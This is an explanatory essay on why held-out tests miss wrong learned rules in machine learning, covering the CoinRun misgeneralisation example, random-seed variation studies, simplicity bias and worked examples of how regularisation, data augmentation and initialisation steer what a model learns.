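# Regularisation, data augmentation and initialisation as remedies for generalisation errors that held-out tests miss

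## What does a held-out test leave undecided?

Developers of machine learning systems usually judge a trained model on examples that they kept out of its training. A model can score perfectly on that test and still have learned the wrong rule, because more than one rule fits the examples. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left-hand end of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels until it reached the coin reliably, and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, and would have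 done so on any held-out levels of the same kind.

So something in the training process other than the data determined which of the two rules the agent learned, and developers have some control over it.

### What the test measures

Start with the source of the examples, the training distribution P. It yields pairs of an input X, such as a photograph, and a correct label Y. A predictor f turns inputs into labels, a loss ℓ puts a number on how wrong each answer is, and the risk of f is its average loss over everything that P can produce:

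R_P(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) from P.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, searches for a predictor with a low average loss on a finite sample from P. Since a model can memorise that sample, developers estimate the risk on a held-out test, a random set of examples from P that were not used in training. This is also called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a good result as a kind of contract about future performance. The contract covers only average performance on data from P. Data from any other source, such as a new hospital's camera or a game level with the coin in the middle, are out-of-distribution.

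Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. The network's architecture, optimiser, batch size and learning rate all contribute to it. Developers mostly choose the last three to make training run smoothly, but they can also change the bias deliberately. Regularisation adds a penalty or limit to training, such as a penalty on large weights, to favour some solutions over others. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as a mirrored photograph of a cow, where the developer knows that the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. Initialisation sets the weights from which training starts, which are either random or the product of earlier training.

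### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner without a bias could not learn anything beyond its examples. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible inputs, and training supplies the labels of six. The other two can be labelled yes or no in four combinations, all of which fit the training data. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets half of those two labels right on average across the four combinations.

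David Wolpert proved the no free lunch theorem in 1996. It states that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). A learner beats chance only because it favours some ways of labelling the unseen examples over others, and the correct labels happen to be among those it favours.

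Goldblum and colleagues think people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Fewer than one in a million random strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real sets of labels compress far better. Neural networks also tend to produce outputs with short descriptions, even before training. One general preference for simplicity can therefore work for many problems, without a bias tailored to each.

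That is a good explanation of why held-out scores are so often high. It doesn't help with CoinRun, where both rules are simple. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems that a learner cannot solve from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

### A set of equally good predictors

In D'Amour and colleagues' formal account, a model specification fixes a function class F, which contains every predictor that some setting of the weights can produce. F has a subset F\* of predictors whose risk on P is close to the lowest attainable. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different members of F\*. This does no harm as long as they all behave alike in use. But if they behave differently on data from other distributions, a process that responds only to risk on P returns an arbitrary member of F\*, even when F\* contains exactly the predictor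 the developer wants.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on a disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair of values about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5%. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. More early case counts would barely help. Epidemiologists solve the problem with other information, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

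Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, since they often have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues showed mathematically that, for one simplified type of network, two copies with independently drawn random features have indistinguishable error on P, but a small shift in the inputs can triple the error of one and hardly affect the other.

### Changing only the random seed

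No one can list the members of F\* for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They ran a working training process many times, changing only something nobody would regard as a design decision, usually the random seed. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran each on stress tests built to reveal which of several equally well-scoring rules a model has learned. Widely varying scores on a stress test indicate that the training process did not determine that aspect of behaviour. They also tested whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce.

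The computer vision study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy showed no reliable correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images, so choosing the model with the best held-out score would not reliably have picked the most robust one. On photographs with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Using a larger model that had first trained on 300 million other images reduced the standard deviation on pixelated photographs to 0.8 points, but raised it from 0.8 to 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

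The language study used BERT, a 340-million-parameter text model that was then a standard starting point for language tasks. The team pretrained it five times on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are, and the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. A model that ignores gender should show no difference between the two comparisons. Across the 100 models, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

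On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model, so changing the seed affected this behaviour about as much as changing the design. The task did not require the stereotype, since some of the accurate models had weak gender correlations.

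The evidence from some case studies is weaker. For a classifier of skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more between random seeds than overall accuracy did, but the samples were small, and the variation looked clearly larger than noise for only one skin type.

A wide spread across seeds shows underspecification, but a narrow one does not rule it out. Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same mistake across several seeds because the inductive bias pushed every run towards the same wrong rule. Varying the seed samples only the part of F\* that one training setup can reach, which is why D'Amour and colleagues regard their own figures as underestimates.

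Newer models than BERT and ResNet-50 behave similarly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model, using 460 hours of clean recordings and six seeds. The six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out clean speech. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version with the best held-out score was the worst of the six. All six started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Most of the spread remained when dropout was disabled. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

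If two runs of one method can differ significantly, a significant difference between two methods is weaker evidence of superiority than it appears. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this argument for medical imaging, with simulations of how much variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one model better.

### Three ways to pass the test and still be wrong

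Underspecification can cause a model to score well on a held-out test and then perform poorly in use, but two other failures look much the same from outside and need different treatment.

In the mildest case, a good average conceals a bad subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it had an 87% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A radiologist who looked through the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team labelled the test images accordingly and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax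 cases in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, although untreated patients are the ones in danger. Someone had to think of this breakdown and label the images for it, but the existing test set contained all the images needed to find the problem.

In CoinRun, breaking down the test results by subgroup would not have helped, because the coin (the intended feature) is always at the right-hand end (the shortcut) in the data. Two predictors that agree on every input P can produce have the same risk, and the same accuracy in every subgroup of every held-out test, however large. To distinguish them, somebody has to think of testing an input from outside P, such as a level where the coin has been moved.

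In real data, a shortcut and the intended feature seldom agree on every example, but near-perfect agreement is almost as bad. If they disagree on one example in a thousand, a model that follows the shortcut loses at most 0.1 percentage points of held-out accuracy, about as much as ResNet-50's accuracy changed with a different seed.

The remaining failure is worse, because the best predictor on P has to use the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an example from images of handwritten digits, in which a model had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. A model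 that looks only at colour is right about 85% of the time on such data. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on new data in which the colours mostly matched the opposite label. A model that saw the images in grey scored about 73% on both. On a held-out test from the training distribution, the model that uses colour scores well above the grey one, so a developer who chooses by that test will choose it.

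D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, and cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so a predictor that ignores it would be less accurate on the training distribution. But the ink would be absent in a clinic that used the classifier to make the first judgement.

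The distinction affects how much accuracy a remedy sacrifices. When the data leave the choice open, a developer can steer training towards the intended feature without lowering the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result of this kind for a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Shifting the recorded time of day changed the model's forecasts by an amount that varied with the seed. A version trained without the time stamps did equally well on the held-out test. With the coloured digits, however, giving up the shortcut lowers training accuracy by about 14 points, and a developer has to justify the lower score by arguing about where the model will be used.

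### High averages in 2026

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, but a high average score still doesn't show how consistently a model answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the same logic but change the names, order or layout. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a family counted only if all 16 answers were right (four tries at each of four questions), the same models averaged 86%. Small gaps between models also widened. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5, for example, grew from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on the strict measure.

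Much of that drop follows arithmetically from scoring whole families instead of single questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of the questions. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed 77% of the families, and it actually completed 80.5%. A small rate of random errors is enough to produce such figures, so the drop alone does not show that a model has learned a wrong rule. On average, about half of the shortfall came from run-to-run variation and the other half from questions that a model got wrong every time.

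In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions. In the whole exam, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which need not involve a shortcut. But about 8% were classified, by a language model that Kelly and colleagues used to sort the errors, as cases where the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that made this one different, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. In ordinary text, a well-known riddle and its answer nearly always appear together, much as the coin and the right-hand wall did.

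## Which solution does a network learn when nothing steers it?

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a neural network usually learns one of the simpler ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Many of them think it is why very large networks generalise at all, and it is also a standard explanation for why networks learn shortcuts.

### What counts as simple

Kolmogorov complexity is the textbook measure of simplicity, but it can't be computed in general, so experimenters use substitutes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, move in small steps from one training example to another and add up how much the network's output changes. The less it changes, the simpler the function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, count a rule as simple if a network can learn it from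 few examples.

These measures can give different results. The question "Is an odd number of these switches on?" is short, but flipping any one switch changes the answer, so the function is about as complex as it could be by the first measure. Mingard (2025) treats it as a special case in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* because networks generalise badly on it. In practice, whether a function counts as simple depends on the kind of network.

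### Where the preference comes from

Part of the preference exists before training. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones. Mingard studied networks with random weights on yes-or-no inputs and found that the probability of getting a function f has a ceiling of roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f)),

where K(f) is the complexity of f. The constant a is 1 for many networks and falls when the random weights vary more widely. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), this is why solutions that generalise take up so much of the space of possible weights. A search through that space will probably come across a simple solution first.

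The strength of the preference depends heavily on the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice for simple networks is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Teney and colleagues randomly altered the weights of trained networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. The alterations produced complex functions much more often in a network with specially learned activation functions than in one with ReLUs. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from choices of architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps.

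Gradient descent adds a bias of its own. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how simplified networks, with no activation functions and small starting weights, learn the patterns in their data one at a time, strongest first. A pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn. If the strong patterns already predict the labels, little error remains to drive the learning of weaker ones.

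### When the shortcut is the simpler rule

Marty and colleagues explain shortcuts by comparing learning with data compression. Imagine a learner that must transmit all the training labels in as few bits as possible. It first describes a rule, then corrects the rule's mistakes. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule, the cost is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

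Suppose a rule based on the background of a photograph takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.1 excess bits per example, while a rule based on the animal takes 1,100 bits and adds none. The background rule takes fewer bits in total until there are 10,000 examples, after which the animal rule takes fewer. But if the background predicts the label perfectly, both rules have D = 0 and no amount of data will make the learner switch. This is the case in CoinRun, where "go right" probably has the lower L because a network can follow it without recognising a coin.

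To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour was easier to learn than their shape but predicted the label less well. Networks with little training data relied on colour, and networks with more data relied on shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Real networks switched more gradually than the theory's ideal learner, which always uses one feature at a time.

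The preference can be strong enough to override a better predictor. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, accuracy was 0.81% in the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle. Retraining only the last layer, on data with equal numbers of each combination, raised worst-group accuracy to 71%, which shows that the network had already learned a good deal about vehicles.

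### Two grammar rules that agree on every training sentence

Parts of the training data that seem irrelevant to the choice between rules can affect which rule is easier to learn. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with the hierarchical rule of English grammar, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules pick the same word in this sentence and in every other question in the training data and the held-out test.

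The linear and hierarchical rules form different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause about singing, so the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The out-of-distribution test consisted entirely of such sentences, so a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

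The second task was to put a sentence into the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", the verb becomes "smiles" whether it agrees with the subject or with the nearest noun. If "peacock" is changed to "peacocks", a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write "smile" instead of "smiles".

Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each version of the data, and every model reached 100% on the held-out test. They varied the share of sentences with a centre-embedded clause, one that interrupts the main clause as "who doesn't sing" does. The training questions could not include these sentences, because the two rules would then give different answers. But the models also practised repeating statements word for word, and those statements could be of any kind. When none of the repeated statements had a centre-embedded clause, none of the 50 models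 learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. The repeated statements therefore largely determined which rule the models used to form questions, even though they contained no information about forming questions.

Qin and colleagues' explanation is based on the effort of predicting the next word. Without centre-embedded clauses, a verb comes soon after its subject, and a model can do well by looking at the last few words. When sentences contain these clauses, the distance varies and the inserted clause has its own verb, so tracking the sentence's tree structure is more efficient. A model that already does this for repetition would need few extra bits to apply the hierarchical rule to questions, which fits Marty and colleagues' account.

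Adding just 1% of statements without centre-embedded clauses to the training mixture made the models significantly less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. At 99%, the models consistently followed the linear rule. In the tense task, most training runs did worse than chance on the simpler test sentences when 5% of the training sentences had centre-embedded clauses, but most learned the hierarchical rule as the share rose to 50%.

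Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out test stayed perfect, but in some runs accuracy on the out-of-distribution test rose and fell until the end of training. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%, and when 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, some seeds settled at 100% and others at 0%. Qin and colleagues infer from these curves that each part of the data supports a different rule and that an unstable run never settles on either. Stopping such a run a little earlier or later could produce a model that behaves quite differently but has the same held-out score.

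Stability also depended on how varied the sentences were. The team kept the number of repeated statements at 50,000, all with centre-embedded clauses, and varied the number of distinct sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, training was stable because the models memorised. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and guessed on very different ones. Between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements favoured the linear rule, greater variety among the remaining 1% made the models settle on the linear rule, which is also general but not the intended one.

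These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold for larger models.

### Changing the activation function

If simplicity bias depends on the architecture, a different architecture might suit some tasks better. Teney and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU activation function with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, then an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the network's loss on other data. Each repetition started with new random weights, so the resulting curve worked for the whole task and not just for one set of weights.

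On four standard image datasets, the new activation functions barely improved classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended very close to GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that developers already used widely. Simplicity bias seems nearly optimal for image classification, the kind of task on which researchers developed much of deep learning.

On other tasks, ReLU's bias towards simple functions was a handicap. When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activation functions gave clearly better accuracy on the same images, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. The best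 level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did well where simple functions were enough. On arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, networks with learned activation functions reached high accuracy about ten times faster. A single activation function learned from 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Teney and colleagues also joined handwritten digits and photographs of objects into collages in which both parts predicted the label. ReLU networks used only the digits. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. The team could steer a network towards either part by changing its activation function. However, learning the activation function that favoured photographs required validation images in which the digit did not predict the label, so someone already had to know about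 the shortcut. Even then, the network went back to relying mainly on digits if it was trained for long enough.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same divide in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Learned curves made training on addition two to three times faster. On some algorithmic tasks, standard transformers gave very different results from seed to seed, and the curves removed most of this variation. The improvements rarely transferred to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than a standard transformer. The gains on ordinary text were small. For most of the model sizes tested on children's stories, next-token accuracy rose by about half a percentage point or less.

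### The optimiser as a source of bias

Developers usually choose an optimiser for its speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that this habit comes from problems whose loss is shaped like a single bowl, where every good optimiser reaches the same lowest point. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimisers reach different ones. The architecture determines which functions a network can express, and the optimiser helps determine which of them training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues therefore want researchers to design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, even if training is somewhat slower.

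In one of their examples, a small network learned three tasks in succession, each using handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, starting from identical weights each time. AdamW is a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions.

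Pascanu and colleagues accept that a change to the architecture could have the same effect, but point out that developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model can change the optimiser when it is too late to change the architecture. Not every training setting matters in this way. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs at equal training loss and found that the learning rate had mostly affected speed, while the strength of Adam's adjustment for individual weights still affected how the updates were distributed.

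Experiments with shortcuts have given mixed results on which optimiser is best. Vasudeva and colleagues added a red patch to images of the digit 0 and a green one to images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours for the test. Test accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam, on which AdamW is based. Adam also did better on the images of digits and vehicles, though its worst-group accuracy was only 14%.

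Dragutinović and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a fainter shortcut, a single pixel whose position indicated the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that makes a network learn strong and weak patterns at the same rate. When the pixel was dim, the digit's shape was the stronger pattern, so SGD, which learns the strongest pattern first, led to better accuracy on images without the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better.

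Transformers trained with Muon also missed a rule that those trained with SGD learned. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers by one, two or three places forwards, or by one or three places backwards. The transformer trained with SGD could then also continue sequences that moved two places backwards, which it had never seen. The one trained with Muon could not, apparently because it had learned each kind of step more or less separately. It is unclear whether the same happens in large models, which developers do not yet know how to train stably with SGD.

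### Friend or enemy of the intended rule?

A shortcut can also be the more complicated rule, and then simplicity bias protects against it. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added to each digit image a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise a collection of random patterns. Networks relied mainly on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The larger the collection of patterns, the more images it took before they switched. Here, extra data from the same source made the networks less reliable on data from other sources.

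Simplicity bias therefore helps when the intended rule is simpler than the shortcuts that fit the data about as well, and hurts when one of those shortcuts is simpler. It seems to be a good default on average for classifying images and modelling text. But a developer with a particular task cannot rely much on that average, because which of two rules is simpler depends on more than the rules themselves. Making a pixel brighter, changing the optimiser or using a different set of sentences to repeat was enough to reverse which rule a network learned.

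## How can a penalty, altered data or a different starting point change what is learned?

A developer who knows which feature a model should use can change the inductive bias to favour it. A model with only two weights can illustrate how, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

Reduce CoinRun to two numbers. The coin feature c is 1 when the picture shows a coin and 0 when it doesn't. The wall feature r is 3 when the picture shows the right-hand wall and 0 otherwise (the wall takes up more of the picture). The correct answer is y = c, so the coin is the intended feature and the wall is the shortcut. A linear model predicts

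w1·c + w2·r.

In all the training data and all the held-out data, the coin and the wall appear together, so r = 3c. The prediction is then (w1 + 3·w2)·c, which is right on every example if

w1 + 3·w2 = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair (1, 0) uses only the coin, (0, 1/3) uses only the wall, and (−2, 1) uses both, with a negative weight on the coin. All three have perfect held-out scores.

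Two new inputs show the difference. A coin without a wall is (1, 0), for which the model outputs w1 and the correct output is 1. A wall without a coin is (0, 3), for which the model outputs 3·w2 and the correct output is 0. For any weights that fit the training data, the model's two outputs add up to 1, so its error is the same size on both inputs.

### What ordinary training picks

The model outputs 0 for a picture with neither coin nor wall, whatever its weights, so only the example (1, 3) affects training. The squared loss on this example is e², where the error e is w1 + 3·w2 − 1. The gradient is 2e·(1, 3), so each step of gradient descent changes w2 three times as much as w1. If both weights start at zero, w2 is always three times w1, and training ends where w1 + 9·w1 = 1, at weights (0.1, 0.3). The model then outputs 0.1 for the coin alone and 0.9 for the wall alone, so it has mostly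 learned the wall.

An L2 penalty adds λ·(w1² + w2²) to the loss. When λ is vanishingly small, the penalty only selects among perfect fits, favouring the one with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 1 for (1, 0), about 0.111 for (0, 1/3) and 0.1 for (0.1, 0.3), which is the lowest possible. Starting from zero without a penalty gives the same model. This holds for linear regression in general because, as *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, gradient descent ends at the best fit closest to its starting weights, and the fit closest to zero has the smallest sum of squares.

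The model relies more on the wall only because the wall's numbers are larger. If r were s times c, the two answers would be 1/(1 + s²) for the coin and s²/(1 + s²) for the wall. With s = 1 the model would rely on both equally, and with s = 3 it would rely on the wall nine times as much as on the coin, although the two features predict the label equally well.

### Equal and unequal penalties

It might seem that a stronger penalty would help. Training then minimises

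(w1 + 3·w2 − 1)² + λ·(w1² + w2²).

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so e + λ·w1 = 0 and 3e + λ·w2 = 0. It follows that w2 = 3·w1 for every λ, and the weights are 1/(10 + λ) and 3/(10 + λ). With λ = 10 the weights are (0.05, 0.15), and the model answers 0.05 for the coin and 0.45 for the wall. The answer for the wall is closer to the correct 0, but only because the penalty shrinks every answer, including the one for the training example, which is now 0.5.

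To change the ratio, the developer has to penalise the weights unequally. Suppose the penalty is vanishingly small again but k times heavier on w2, so that training picks the perfect fit with the smallest w1² + k·w2². Substituting w1 = 1 − 3·w2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

w1 = k/(k + 9) and w2 = 3/(k + 9).

Setting k = 1 gives the earlier result. With k = 9, the penalty exactly cancels the wall's advantage in size, and both outputs are 0.5. With k = 100, the weights are about (0.917, 0.028), and the model outputs 0.92 for the coin and 0.08 for the wall. The held-out score is perfect in every case. Getting the wall's output below 0.01 would take a k of about 900.

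### Erasing the wall

To augment the data, the developer copies a training picture, paints over the wall and keeps the answer at 1. The copy is the input (1, 0), which the model gets right only if w1 = 1. The original still requires w1 + 3·w2 = 1, so w2 has to be 0. Gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point. Pasting a wall into a picture without a coin, and keeping the answer at 0, has the same effect.

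Some altered copies do not narrow the choice in this way. Mixup, a popular method, averages two training examples and their labels. Averaging (1, 3) and (0, 0), whose labels are 1 and 0, gives (0.5, 1.5) with the label 0.5. Every pair of weights that fits the original data also fits this new example.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, proved a general version of this contrast for linear models with more weights than examples. Their result uses the span of the data, which is everything that can be made by scaling the training inputs and adding them together. Here the span is the line of multiples of (1, 3). Copies that keep their label can add information by enlarging the span, as the picture with the erased wall does. Mixup examples always stay inside the span, so they can only act as regularisation.

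### Starting from other weights

Now suppose earlier training has left the model with the weights (0.9, 0). It already relies on the coin and answers 0.9 on the training example, which is 0.1 too low. Gradient descent can only add a multiple t of (1, 3), which raises the answer by t + 9t = 10t. So t = 0.01 and training ends at (0.91, 0.03), where the model answers 0.91 for the coin and 0.09 for the wall.

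A model that starts at (0, 0.3) also initially outputs 0.9 on the training example. Training moves it to (0.01, 0.33), where it outputs 0.01 for the coin and 0.99 for the wall.

The head start has to be large, because the wall accounts for nine tenths of whatever the model still has to learn. A start at (0.5, 0), for example, leads to answers of 0.55 and 0.45.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved the general rule as their Theorem 4.1. They consider a linear classifier with logistic loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, under two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W that is smaller than the whole input space, and the loss must have a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

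ŵ = w\* + (the part of w_init at right angles to W),

where w\* lies inside W and depends only on the training data, and w_init is the starting weights.

The proof first shows that, within W, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point, which gradient descent finds. It then shows that training never changes the part of the starting weights at right angles to W, because each gradient is a combination of training inputs. That part also has no effect on any training prediction.

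The same formula holds for the squared loss in the coin example. W is the line through (1, 3), and w\* is (0.1, 0.3). The part of (0.9, 0) perpendicular to that line is (0.81, −0.27), and adding it to w\* gives (0.91, 0.03), as before.

The theorem also shows when a good starting point does not help. If even a few training levels had contained a coin without a wall, the data would span both dimensions, and every starting point would lead to the same final weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that pretraining helps real networks only on inputs unlike any in the training data, and then tested this prediction.

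When the starting weights are random, some of that randomness remains after training. Starting at (0.4, −0.5), the model ends with answers of 0.61 for the coin and 0.39 for the wall. Starting at (−0.2, 0.5), it ends with −0.23 and 1.23. This is one way the random seed can change what a model does on new kinds of input.

An L2 penalty applied equally to all weights removes the remainder, because it pulls the weights towards zero in every direction, including those the data do not constrain. This makes the result consistent across seeds, but it also removes the benefit of a good starting point. With any positive λ and enough training, a model that began at (0.9, 0) ends up with three times as much weight on the wall as on the coin.

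The condition that the loss has a minimum matters too. If a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights then converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that this direction is the same for every starting point. The starting weights remain part of the final weights, but what training adds eventually becomes much larger. In the coin example with logistic loss and a start at (0.9, 0), when the loss has fallen to 0.001, the wall contributes 5.4 to the model's score on the training example and the coin contributes 1.5.

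### Noise as a penalty

The remedies partly overlap. Suppose the developer adds random noise ε, with mean 0 and variance σ², to the wall feature each time the model sees an example. The error becomes e + w2·ε, and the average loss is

E[(e + w2·ε)²] = e² + 2e·w2·E[ε] + w2²·E[ε²] = e² + σ²·w2².

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, leaving the original loss plus a penalty of σ² times the squared weight of the noisy feature. Noise on the wall alone therefore leads to (1, 0), since the average loss is zero only when w2 = 0. Very faint noise on both features, with 100 times the variance on the wall, gives (0.917, 0.028), the same weights as the unequal penalty. Equal noise on both features acts as an ordinary L2 penalty and leaves the ratio of the weights at three to one.

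*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that this equivalence is exact for linear regression. For logistic regression it is approximate, and the penalty also depends on how confident the predictions are. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) had already extended the idea to neural networks. If the noise is small, training with it amounts to penalising the squared slope of the network's output with respect to each input, so the network learns to change its output as little as possible when a training input changes slightly. In a linear model, each slope is the weight on that input.

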